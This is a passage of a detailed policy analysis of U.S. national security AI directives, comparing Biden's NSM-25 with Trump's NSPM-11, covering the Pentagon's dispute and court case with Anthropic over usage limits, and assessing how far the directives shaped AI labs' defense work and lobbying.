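The judges disagreed openly at the hearing on May 19. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Judge Gregory Katsas said that AI would be "totally different" in three months, so it hardly mattered whether the risk lay in the current Claude or the next one. If he is right, Anthropic's inability to alter a model after delivery is much less reassuring, since the Pentagon will soon need a new version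 from the company.

Katsas wrote the September 25 opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Henderson dissented. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued use presented a risk covered by the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also found no constitutional violations, while Lin had found two on much the same facts.

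While both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including those its contractors run for it. Lin ruled against Trump's order to civilian agencies and Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from contractors' other business.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and had excused him from giving the notice Congress required. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition.

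Others in the industry share the concern. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what might make them a supply-chain risk. (CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.)

As of November 20, the court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Those cases give the prediction some support, but three is a small sample.

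### NSPM-11

Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026, while both cases were pending. The memorandum does not name Anthropic, but *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) interprets it as a response to the dispute. Freedberg wrote that Trump wanted close partnerships with AI companies as long as they complied with the Pentagon's demands.

In the text published by the White House, Trump blames earlier administrations for slowing adoption through bureaucracy and for creating "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". The complaint about dependence was fair, but the military still relied on Claude alone for classified work a year into his own term.

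Section 2 sets out four "pillars" of policy:

- **Adoption:** Agencies are to remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced frontier models broadly available "without delay".
- **Adaptation:** They are to adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and can customize or build their own where commercial products do not meet security or mission needs.
- **Assurance:** They are to make sure that AI is reliable and controllable, and that no company or adversary can interfere with systems that staff depend on.
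- **Accountability:** They may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for compliance.

The accountability pillar does not resolve Amodei's concern about surveillance, because he was worried about uses that current law might allow. An agency could follow the memorandum and still use AI for surveillance that Anthropic's policy would have prohibited.

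Section 4(a) gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their buying processes so they could quickly bring in the best models "from multiple vendors". The stated aim was to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Having several models ready would also strengthen the government's position in negotiations. Hegseth had already told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from, a threat that is more credible when those vendors' models are running on the same networks.

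### Whether section 2(c) rules out usage limits

Section 2(c), the assurance pillar, is the part of NSPM-11 that matters most for contracts with labs. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company has the capability to disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system that national security staff depend on, or to prevent its use. The sentence also contains the phrase "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

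A lab clearly could not keep a remote switch that turns off a model during an operation, or secretly replace the model with a version that behaves differently. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* concluded that a company could no longer withdraw a deployed model on its own.

A usage limit that an agency has agreed to in its contract is harder to classify. The strongest reason to think section 2(c) allows it is the word "capability". Lin found that Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was "a purely contractual limit" and that the company had no technical means of enforcing it or observing violations. Claude would still run if an analyst used it for a prohibited purpose, so the limit would not give the company the capability to prevent that use.

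However, a contract can give a company power even without technical controls. If the Pentagon broke the limit, a lab might have the right to suspend service, refuse to supply the next model or ask a court to stop the prohibited use. Trump's instruction to use "contractual clauses" shows he expected agencies to address such powers in their contracts. Michael had already argued in March that Anthropic's terms amounted to an "operational veto".

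The phrase about government approval is also ambiguous. It directly follows "materially modify" and may apply only to changes to the model. If so, a company would be barred from having the capability to prevent a system's use, even if an agency consents. If the phrase applies to all three acts, as The Next Web assumed, an agency that signs a contract containing a usage limit has arguably approved that limit.

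Section 2(c) probably permits a usage limit but not a right to cut off a working system when the government breaks that limit. The provision protects systems that staff already "depend on for their missions". If a lab never agreed to supply its model for autonomous weapons, it is hard to say that troops depend on the model for that purpose. But a usage limit is worth less to a lab that cannot enforce it by suspending service.

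A safety layer like the one reported in OpenAI's deal may fit the words of section 2(c) more closely than Anthropic's limits did. If the lab controls software that can block a request, it has a technical capability to prevent some uses. An agency could address this by approving the software in advance or running the software itself.

For Pentagon contracts, the answer may make little practical difference, because the January strategy already directed the department to insist on "any lawful use," a phrase that does not appear in NSPM-11. The wording of section 2(c) matters more for intelligence agencies outside the Pentagon, such as the CIA, because the January strategy does not bind them.

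### Contract termination and waivers

Section 3(b) requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. Agencies can terminate for default, which treats the company as having failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The rule also covers subcontractors, so a lab could not avoid it by selling through Palantir or a cloud provider.

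Trump did not define a pattern or say how many incidents make one. Refusing a single term in negotiations would seem to fall short, but a lab that asked every agency for the same usage limit might be at risk. The memorandum also gives companies no process for contesting such a finding before an agency acts. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicted that agencies would turn the four pillars into contract requirements and advised AI providers to follow their development closely.

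Agency heads may set up a process for waivers of up to a year where a relationship is necessary for national security. They must report each waiver to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days. The grounds include testing, sharing threat intelligence, and other critical work. These would fit the government's cooperation with Anthropic on Mythos, although the memorandum does not mention it. With a waiver, an agency could keep using a lab's best tool for cyber defense while the government penalized the lab elsewhere.

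### The repeal of NSM-25 and the new deadlines

Section 3(f) rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", a phrase that most naturally covers the 2024 Framework and its lists of prohibited and high-impact uses. Existing laws and the agencies' own policies still applied. Trump also ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems that would be as consistent with OMB's M-25-21 as appropriate. If the new policy follows M-25-21 closely, it could restore testing and impact assessments for high-impact AI. But the repeal took effect immediately, and the replacement was not due for 90 days.

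| Due in 2026 | Task | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| September 3 | Update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Pentagon |
| September 3 | Issue a policy on AI in national security systems | OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems |
| September 3 | Issue a classified annex | Not specified |
| September 3 | Plan secure computing facilities and an AI test range | President's science adviser and OMB |
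| October 3 | Update procurement to bring in models from several vendors | Pentagon and intelligence agencies |
| October 3 | Start partnerships to protect labs' technology | Pentagon, Department of Energy, ODNI and NSA |
| October 3 | Start sharing data and models between agencies | Pentagon, Department of Energy, ODNI and NSA |
| October 3 | Begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts | Office of Personnel Management |
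| October 3 | Introduce an AI curriculum for staff | Pentagon and ODNI |
| October 3 | Submit a security strategy and standard testing methods | Pentagon, ODNI and NSA |

In return for the new conditions, agencies in the partnerships could share intelligence about threats with labs, help vet employees and improve security at data centers. They could also help labs resist distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. Companies can decline to take part.

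It was unclear in early December 2026 whether agencies had met these deadlines. Trump did not require them to publish most of the documents, and the annex is secret, so the absence of published documents is poor evidence that the work is unfinished. Outsiders would learn most from the revised Directive 3000.09 and the policy on national security systems, which should show what limits remain on the government's own use of AI.

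The directive could matter a great deal to labs that have accepted "any lawful use". If the Pentagon relaxes its requirements for human judgment, it will be able to use their models in weapons in more ways without changing their contracts. Crowell & Moring thought the update might radically change the U.S. approach to AI in warfare. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favored a more modest update and warned that people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. That disagreement would also make a contractual ban on such weapons hard to apply.

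Trump ordered yearly reviews of the directive because AI is changing quickly. Yearly reviews are sensible for a policy that went more than a decade between its 2012 and 2023 versions, but they also give Pentagon leaders a regular chance to loosen the limits.

EPIC wrote that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to civil liberties and privacy. The criticism is strongest for the period after the repeal, when agencies had broad principles but no longer had the Framework's specific prohibitions. The administration argues in the memorandum that an unbroken chain of command already makes officials accountable. A chain of command identifies who is responsible for a misuse of AI, but it does not help anyone outside the agency discover one.

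Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI would leave Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Hearings could reveal how agencies interpret section 2(c) and how often they grant waivers. Changing the terms permanently would require a statute, since a later president could revoke NSPM-11 as easily as Trump revoked NSM-25.

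## How the Biden and Trump directives differ

Trump left NSM-25 and the 2024 Framework in force for more than 16 months after he took office. So throughout 2025, defense and intelligence agencies had Trump's encouragement to buy AI while Biden's limits on its use still applied. The table compares Biden's 2024 directives with Trump's as they stood in December 2026.

| Point | Biden, 2024 | Trump, December 2026 |
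|---|---|---|
| Reason for adopting AI | Avoid losing ground to rivals, while protecting rights and safety | Secure American dominance and equip troops, without delay from bureaucracy |
| Who tests models | A civilian institute runs voluntary tests for dangerous abilities; agencies test models for their own use | Agencies test under methods from the Pentagon, NSA and ODNI; labs may still give the government early access |
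| Uses forbidden to agencies | Nine uses specific to AI, most with conditions | Censorship, embedding ideological bias, and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
| Demands on labs | Few direct demands; agencies need information about a model's data for high-impact uses | No power to disable systems in use; "any lawful use" terms at the Pentagon; neutrality rules for language models |
| Competition among vendors | Simpler contracting for newcomers and systems that work together | Fast access to models from several vendors, so that none is indispensable |
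| Openness to the public | Yearly waiver totals and unclassified oversight reports where possible | Some methods and policies may be published; no yearly totals required |
| International norms | Promote shared rules through the UN, the G7 and alliances | Gather intelligence on foreign AI and work with allies against threats |

### What both presidents wanted

Both presidents expected the best models to come from private companies. Biden told agencies to draw on industry's products. Trump's NSPM-11 likewise tells them to start with commercial or open-source technology, but allows them to build their own AI where commercial products do not meet security or mission needs. Both presidents also wanted agencies to share models, train their staff and hire more specialists.

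Trump directly told agencies to update their procurement processes, while Biden had asked a working group for recommendations. Both presidents wanted several vendors, but Biden emphasized helping inexperienced companies compete and getting good value, while Trump was more concerned that a single vendor might gain power over the government. The same contracts could serve both aims, but if the Pentagon only wants alternatives to one lab, it could stop after signing up a few large companies, which would do little for small newcomers.

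Chief AI officers also remain, though NSPM-11 does not mention them. OMB's M-25-21 still requires them for work outside national security systems, and the Pentagon has its own. However, the Framework is no longer in effect, so they have lost the power it gave them to grant or refuse waivers for high-impact uses in intelligence and military operations.

Both directives also include accountability through the chain of command. Biden called in NSM-25 for military AI to operate within "a responsible human chain of command and control". Trump made that chain the main safeguard. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Council on Foreign Relations), Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, wrote that experts from both parties had long favored this kind of human responsibility.

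### Different dangers, different limits

Biden and Trump both cited competition with rivals to justify adopting AI. Biden also warned that AI systems without protections could cause harm even without malicious intent, while Trump was more concerned that American troops would get good tools too late. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy (Department of War, 2026) opens with Trump's goal of "global Artificial Intelligence (AI) dominance".

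This difference shaped the limits on agencies. For example, the Framework reserved final asylum decisions for people, but NSPM-11 has no such rule. NSPM-11's ban on "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance adds little to existing law. Its ban on embedding ideological bias goes further, but officials may disagree about what counts as ideological.

*Speed Over Caution* (2026), a staff analysis from the military affairs publication Small Wars Journal, ranked these bans among the clearest civil liberties commitments in any U.S. AI policy document. That seems too generous, because the Framework was much more specific. The analysis also noted that NSPM-11 sets up no dedicated oversight or reporting to enforce the bans.

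EPIC also objected to NSPM-11's references to the privacy of "American citizens", since constitutional and privacy protections also cover many noncitizens. Trump cannot remove those protections with a memorandum, and NSPM-11 also requires agencies to follow the Constitution. The wording could still mislead an official who reads the memorandum without checking the law.

### Testing moves closer to the buyer

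Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, contrasted Biden's voluntary testing through a civilian standards body with Trump's decision to bring testing "in-house" and make assurance a contract term. NSPM-11 defines four qualities that agencies must look for:

- **Reliability:** the system performs as required under given conditions.
- **Robustness:** it keeps performing as circumstances vary, including outside its intended conditions.
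- **Steerability:** people can shape its internal behavior to pursue given objectives.
- **Controllability:** people can monitor it and take corrective action.

Nguyen's contrast is useful but somewhat overstated, because Biden had already left agencies to decide whether a model suited their own national security work. Voluntary government access to models before release also continued under Trump. Days before issuing NSPM-11, Trump signed an executive order asking labs to submit advanced models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*.

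The larger change was to the civilian institute's role in national security policy. Biden addressed NSM-25 to the Commerce Department, among others, and gave its institute a long list of tasks. Trump did not address NSPM-11 to the department or give it any part in writing the new testing methods. The Pentagon and intelligence agencies know their missions better than the institute does, but they also want to use the models they are testing. An outside tester would have less reason to overlook a weakness that might delay deployment.

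### Waivers for safeguards and waivers for vendors

NSM-25 neither required agencies to accept labs' usage limits nor penalized labs for having them. Under NSPM-11, a lab that repeatedly insists on such limits risks losing its contracts.

Both administrations allowed waivers of up to a year if officials justified them. Biden's waivers let an agency skip a safeguard when following it would create unacceptable problems, while Trump's let an agency keep working with a company whose contract it would otherwise have to end.

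According to Carahsoft's *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, the Pentagon used Hegseth's strategy to demand "any lawful use" terms and quick access to new models from labs. It also planned to set benchmarks for a model's "objectivity" within 90 days and make them a primary criterion for buying models. Biden's procurement objectives had included measures of safety, security and trustworthiness. A fair test of factual accuracy could serve both administrations' aims, though a test of political neutrality would be harder to agree on.

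### Less public reporting and a narrower foreign policy

Biden's directives provided little transparency, but they required departments to publish yearly waiver totals and any categories they added to the Framework's lists of prohibited and high-impact AI. With those totals, outsiders could have asked why one department had far more waivers than another.

NSPM-11 orders a new policy on AI in national security systems, including "reporting requirements", but does not specify who will receive the reports. Trump also promised "rigorous oversight", but Small Wars Journal (2026) pointed out that NSPM-11 does not explain who would conduct it or what it would involve.

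On foreign policy, Biden gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for promoting international norms on AI, including in military use. The strategy had to cover work with the UN and the G7 and engagement with competitors. The deadline fell a month into Trump's term. Trump instead told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize intelligence on foreign AI, including foreign governance and policies that threaten U.S. interests. He also told the State Department to develop a strategy for addressing those threats with allies.

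NSM-25 repeatedly mentions international law and human rights, while NSPM-11 mentions neither. The military must still follow the laws of war, and NSPM-11 requires compliance with applicable law. But repealing the Framework removed its instruction to follow the 2023 political declaration on military AI.

### One surveillance request under both sets of rules

Suppose a military command has lawfully intercepted foreign communications. It wants a commercial model to summarize the messages and rank the people in them, some of whom may be Americans, for further surveillance.

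Some requirements are the same under either president. The system handles intelligence, so it is a national security system and OMB's ordinary AI rules do not apply. An official must authorize it to operate on the command's network. Surveillance law also applies, so the command cannot target someone just because a model ranks them highly, and it may need a court order to target an American.

#### November 2024

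The command's choice of model would depend heavily on the labs' terms. Late that month, it could consider Claude, which Palantir offered for data classified up to secret. Anthropic allowed selected agencies to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, so summaries would probably be acceptable if the command qualified. The command would be wise to get Anthropic's written agreement before using Claude to rank people, especially Americans.

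OpenAI had listed communications surveillance as a prohibited use that January, so the command might need an exception from OpenAI too. The command could also download Llama, which Meta had recently opened to U.S. defense agencies, and run it on its own computers.

The Framework's prohibitions already applied. The command could not rank someone for surveillance solely because they had exercised a protected right, such as attending a lawful protest. The command had to warn readers if it circulated an intelligence report based only on the model's summaries. An analyst who used a summary to find relevant messages and then read the originals would raise fewer problems.

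The ranking would probably count as a high-impact use of AI under the White House Framework, because it could help classify people as security threats. But agencies did not have to begin the minimum practices until April 22, 2025, so in November 2024 the command could start ranking people without the impact assessment, realistic testing or independent review that those practices include.

From late April, the command would have to complete those steps, stop using the model, or get a waiver from the Pentagon's chief AI officer. It would also have to check whether the model made more mistakes about some groups, for example because the model misunderstood a dialect.

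A careful command might do some of this earlier. CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness*, an undated Pentagon guide, asks teams to say who will authorize a system and whether they have a plan for continuous monitoring and security incidents. It also refers them to the Framework.

#### December 2026

Two years later, the command has more suppliers to consider. OpenAI, Google and other companies have agreements to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Claude is not an ordinary option because the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk still applies to Pentagon systems.

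The Pentagon's deadline for adding "any lawful use" language to contracts was July 8, so the contract should now include it, and a lab's policy against surveillance would no longer prevent that use. The command also needs the assurance against vendor interference that section 2(c) of NSPM-11 requires. The public does not know whether every contract contains these terms or some labs negotiated exceptions.

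Security approval is still necessary. A separate White House memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, sets out cybersecurity governance for national security systems, including the NSA director's role. Other approvals may be easier to avoid. GovCIO reported that Hegseth's strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery. The board could presumably waive a Pentagon testing rule, but not the president's instruction in NSPM-11 to test AI.

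That instruction is much less detailed than the Framework. The command must test the model and be able to monitor and correct it. NSPM-11 does not require it to compare error rates across groups, use an independent reviewer or show that the benefits outweigh the risks. The governance policy due on September 3 might restore some of these steps, but no public version appears to have been released by early December.

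The repeal of the Framework also ended the specific ban on using AI to rank someone solely for attending a protest. The Constitution and older intelligence rules may still protect Americans from this. Foreigners abroad lose less protection than it might seem, because the Framework's ban covered only rights protected by the Constitution and U.S. domestic law.

Comparing these two months understates what the repeal changed, because most of Biden's safeguards were not yet due in November 2024. In May 2026, the command would have faced both the Framework's full requirements and the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" terms. A month later, the repeal had removed the detailed requirements but left the Pentagon's demand in place.

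### A change of tone or substance?

Horowitz found "more continuity than change" in NSPM-11 once he set aside its criticism of Biden. The provisions on commercial models, procurement and human responsibility support that reading. So does the reaction of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI safeguards. Its president, Brad Carson, quoted by Rocco in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, praised Trump's focus on technical talent, secure computing and testing, all of which Biden's memorandum had covered.

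EPIC's criticism supports the opposite reading, that the repeal changed what agencies may do and what they must do first. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) also described NSPM-11 as reversing several Biden-era oversight requirements. The strongest evidence is that the repeal removed the Framework's prohibitions and minimum practices, and that vendors face new penalties. The rules have changed even if officials voluntarily continue some of the old precautions.

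Small Wars Journal's staff took a position between the two. They thought Trump had kept Biden's language on human accountability and civil liberties but dropped his layers of review before deployment. They said the new approach pursues speed and safety in parallel, instead of requiring a system to pass safety checks first. Testing a system while it is in use can work for a tool that drafts routine documents, but it is riskier for a model that helps choose surveillance targets, because correcting the model later does not undo the intrusion.

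The case for continuity is therefore more convincing for how agencies buy AI than for how they control its use. Horowitz himself doubted whether people would trust the Trump White House to carry out the accountability provisions. His doubt matters more under NSPM-11 than it would have under NSM-25, because there are now fewer written rules to check officials' judgment against.

Autonomous weapons could become another major difference, depending on how the Pentagon revises Directive 3000.09. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that the existing directive keeps weapons within geographic limits and ensures that operators can terminate their use. Gallego feared that weaker safeguards would endanger civilians and American troops. Any effect on the use of frontier models may lie mostly in the future. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over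 Autonomous Weapon Systems* found no public evidence that the Pentagon was using such a model inside an autonomous weapon.

Nguyen thought the dispute with Anthropic had not settled whether labs, the executive branch, courts or Congress should set the limits. He favored Congress, which could write limits that a new president cannot simply revoke. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved such a framework for military AI on June 10, as part of the annual defense bill. The committee emphasized human judgment and responsibility but also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

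## How far the directives moved the labs

Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all relaxed their limits on defense work. In the same period, two presidents pushed agencies to use more AI. This overlap does not show that the directives caused the labs to change their policies. There are four plausible explanations of the connection, and they lead to different predictions.

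| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Demand: the directives created a market, and the labs followed | Labs move after a directive, or after learning that one is coming. Labs in countries without such an order lag behind. |
| Cover: the directives made planned moves easier to defend | Preparations predate the directive. Labs announce their moves soon after it and cite it. |
| Lobbying: the labs shaped the directives | Labs make requests first, and the requests turn up in the text, including unusual ones. |
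| Pressure: refusing the government became costly | Labs give ground after a threat or a change of power. Holdouts suffer. |

More than one of these can be true of the same lab. The labs also wanted revenue, worried about Chinese competitors and watched one another, and any of these motives might have led them to work with defense customers without a directive. Five labs are too few for a statistical test, so any judgment of the directives' effect has to rest on dates, documents and comparisons.

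### Timing and anticipation

OpenAI dropped its military ban nine months before NSM-25 was issued, and Anthropic wrote its exceptions for intelligence agencies four months before. The memorandum could still have influenced both changes, because Executive Order 14110 had called for it in October 2023. Judging by dates alone, the labs could have made every one of their 2024 moves in anticipation of it.

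The October 2023 order cannot explain earlier events. In August 2023, DARPA announced its AI Cyber Challenge with several labs as partners, and the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima. When OpenAI later explained its policy change, it cited the DARPA work, not the order. So the Pentagon was already a potential customer, and at least one lab was adjusting its rules to fit projects it already had.

Meta also had government users early. In March 2024 it answered a request for comments on open models from the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration. Meta (2024) wrote that it had heard from departments and agencies across the government that were building tools on Llama 2. These were presumably civilian tools, because Meta's policy still banned military use. Meta also argued in these comments that American leadership in open-source AI would serve national security,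 eight months before it lifted the ban for U.S. agencies.

Meta's opening of Llama and Anthropic's partnership with Palantir and Amazon both came within two weeks of NSM-25. Neither company could have lined up its partners that quickly, so both must have been preparing before the memorandum came out. They more likely anticipated the memorandum, or used it as cover for existing plans, than simply responded to it.

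A directive gives a company cover from criticism mainly if the company mentions it. Meta and Anthropic did not, which makes their moves harder to explain this way. The explanation best fits OpenAI's move, out of all the labs' moves in 2024. In its statement of October 24, OpenAI welcomed the new opening for national security work and disclosed that it had spent months building a process to review such work.

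Trump's 2025 directives came too late to explain most of this. Only Google changed its policy after he took office, and all four Pentagon awards preceded the AI Action Plan. The plan could have had more influence on the civilian offers that followed. In September 2025, Meta's *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* (2025) presented a government-wide arrangement for Llama as "bolstering the objectives outlined in America's AI Action Plan". GSA's announcement (2025) contains the same phrase. The two evidently coordinated their texts, so the phrase is weak evidence of why Meta wanted the arrangement. Agencies could already download Llama for free, and the arrangement mainly saved them from negotiating terms one by one.

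### What the labs asked for in March 2025

The AI Action Plan is the best place to look for the labs' influence on the government, because the White House asked for proposals and published them. It made the request on February 6, 2025, and set a deadline of March 15. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, lists 10,068 responses on its page *Comments Received in Response to*.

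OpenAI made the most detailed requests about defense. Lehane (2025), its vice president of global affairs, called federal adoption of AI "unacceptably low", especially among national security staff. He wrote that FedRAMP security reviews took 12 to 18 months, against one to three months for the commercial equivalent. He suggested a faster path for companies that met certain criteria and perhaps a temporary waiver, which he thought could give agencies new services about a year sooner. One suggested criterion was that a company's own model rank in the top 20 on a recognized test, which would have helped OpenAI and its main rivals but not contractors that resell other companies' models.

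Lehane also wanted agencies to use "other transaction" agreements and similar routes to buy from frontier labs, "not just their legacy IT providers". He asked the government to speed up facility clearances, which companies need for classified work and which could take a year or more to get. He wanted it to pay for custom models trained on classified data, for tasks such as satellite imagery analysis or classified nuclear work.

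OpenAI described the projects in this last request as ones "for which there may be no commercial market". A lab needs little encouragement to sell the government a general-purpose model it has already built for everyone else, but it has much less reason to build a model for nuclear specialists unless someone commits to paying for it. Lehane also supported government purchase guarantees for computing infrastructure, partly because they would show investors that there would be demand. OpenAI was asking the government to signal demand with financial commitments five months after Sullivan said the government had sent a demand signal.

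Anthropic (2025) proposed that the government identify every case in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to that work where appropriate. It asked the White House to include substantial AI purchases in the president's budget and to direct the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to use "the full extent of their existing authorities" to speed up AI research and buying. It also urged the White House to keep using NSM-25 and the 2024 Framework.

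Among other requests, Anthropic called in March 2025 for the "creation" of a joint Pentagon and ODNI working group that would recommend faster procurement to the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council. NSM-25 had already ordered such a group, with a deadline that had passed more than three months earlier. Either the group did not exist, or it worked so quietly that a lab with classified business, which evidently knew the memorandum, did not treat it as existing. This is a poor sign for a directive that was supposed to pull labs toward the government.

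In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google asked the government to keep using several clouds and models for national security. It also asked that agencies accept one another's security approvals and that policymakers act against restrictive licensing and bundling by older vendors. Google did not name any vendors, but the complaint fits Microsoft, its rival in cloud computing and office software.

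Google also recommended preserving the existing rules on restricted uses, high-impact AI and the monitoring of AI in national security. These are the main parts of the 2024 Framework, though Google did not name it. The two suppliers had a commercial reason to want to keep limits on their customer, because a limit that binds every agency keeps a cautious lab from losing business to a less cautious one. In 2026, Anthropic found that defending a limit alone was much harder.

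Meta mainly asked for support for open models. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* reports that the company urged agencies to use them wherever possible, arguing that they were more secure, easier to customize and better for national security. Meta also wanted to prevent export controls on open models, and Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes its warning that such controls would take the United States out of the race with China.

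Microsoft's priorities were electricity, data and training. PYMNTS reported that the company also supported using AI in defense, but a summary of the filing seen by Axios (2025) included no request about defense purchasing. Microsoft was already an established defense supplier, so it had less need for a new route into the defense market.

| Request | Made by | In the AI Action Plan? |
|---|---|---|
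| AI tools for all federal staff who could use them | Anthropic | Yes |
| Federal testing of models for national security risks | Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes |
| A choice of several models | Google | Yes, through a GSA "toolbox" for all agencies |
| Threat-sharing between labs and intelligence agencies | Anthropic | Partly: a center to share AI threats with critical infrastructure, and help for labs' security |
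| Government use of open models | Meta | Partly: praise for open models, but no instruction to prefer them |
| Faster or waived cloud security reviews | OpenAI; Google also wanted faster reviews | Not among the steps for government or defense adoption |
| Funding for custom classified models | OpenAI | Not among those steps |
| Faster facility clearances | OpenAI | Not among those steps |
| Keep the Framework's safeguards | Anthropic, Google | Not mentioned |

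The labs had the most success with broad requests and much less with requests for specific changes that would have made it easier to sell to the Pentagon. Officials may still have acted on those specific requests, since the government could act on clearances or security reviews without putting them in a plan. The Pentagon did use "other transaction" agreements to buy from four labs that summer, but Lehane had been supporting existing policy on such purchases. He had asked officials to "continue" evaluating these agreements and praised a Pentagon effort already under way to modernize software buying.

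Several observers thought the labs had done very well overall. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said the plan "reads like the wish list for Silicon Valley’s big A.I. firms". Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan* said the administration appeared ready to give the big companies nearly everything except copyright exemptions. Anthropic wrote that many of the recommendations reflected its own submission. Its list of matches was somewhat generous, because it included tasking OMB with addressing resource constraints on federal adoption, which is not among the steps for government adoption in AGORA's copy of the plan.

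A match between a lab's request and the plan is also weak evidence of influence when thousands of people asked for similar things, so matches on unusual requests are better evidence. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a Georgetown University student paper by Dinesh, gives two good examples. OpenAI had asked for data centers to be excluded from some environmental reviews, which the plan recommended. Meta had asked for a nationwide permit for data centers under the Clean Water Act, which the plan proposed exploring.

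Some of the paper's other inferences are weaker. Dinesh argued that the similarities could not be coincidence, because agencies must by law consider the comments they receive. But that duty applies when agencies make regulations, and the plan was a set of recommendations. He also credited Meta with the section on open models because, he said, no other top AI company had discussed the subject. But OpenAI said in its submission that the country needed both open and closed models, and IBM and Mistral had also argued for open models.

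The plan also went against some of the labs' requests. Google, OpenAI and Meta all wanted looser export controls in some form, but the plan called for stricter enforcement. That favored Anthropic, which had asked for tighter controls, though it objected that summer to the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China. CSET noted that the plan left out immigration, although Google and many others had stressed the need for foreign talent. The plan also said the government would buy only models free of "ideological bias", a condition that was in none of the labs' procurement proposals. Axios' *Trump's AI Action Plan gives AI industry lots to smile about* (2025) called this condition a "time bomb" for the companies.

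The evidence therefore supports the lobbying explanation, but mostly for data centers and general adoption. On defense, the labs made their requests after they had already entered the market. The clearest evidence against the explanation is that two labs asked the White House to keep the Framework's safeguards, and Trump repealed them 15 months later.

### What executives, officials and court records say

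Public statements about motive deserve some suspicion, because companies would rather talk about protecting soldiers than about revenue, and officials like to credit their own policies. Sullivan and GSA both gave White House policy some of the credit, but the CDAO, which signed the Pentagon's contracts with the labs, did not.

The labs cited China in most of their explanations, and their concern may be sincere. But Platformer observed that OpenAI and Meta both used DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose R1 model had caused alarm in January 2025, to justify policies they had wanted before DeepSeek was widely known. If labs could use China to support any request, then citing it in a statement about defense work does not tell us much about why a lab took that work.

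Anthropic's relationship with the government is better documented because the two sides ended up in court. By its own account, the company already had national security customers by mid-2024, before NSM-25. The relationship started without a directive and then grew through Amazon's and Palantir's existing government business.

The court record suggests that labs faced few consequences for saying no to the government until the fall of 2025. Anthropic kept its ban on weapons work and still won a Pentagon agreement with the same maximum value as the other labs' agreements. That changed with the dispute over "all lawful uses", in which Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions and the government punished it for keeping two.

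Anthropic clearly changed its terms under pressure, but that pressure came from Pentagon negotiators several months before Hegseth put the demand into a department-wide strategy. The eight companies that agreed in May 2026 to supply classified networks had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and had also seen a large customer looking for new suppliers. The public record does not show which mattered more to them.

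The labs may have faced milder pressure earlier. By Platformer's count, the word "safety" appears once each in OpenAI's and Google's March 2025 submissions and never in Meta's. Five months before, OpenAI had named safety as one of the four values guiding its national security work. Between the two, Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI race. Labs adjusted their language to the new administration, and Google may have adjusted its AI principles for the same reason. But a company can also drop a word because the request it is answering is about dominance, and there is no sign that anyone threatened Google.

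### Labs without an American order

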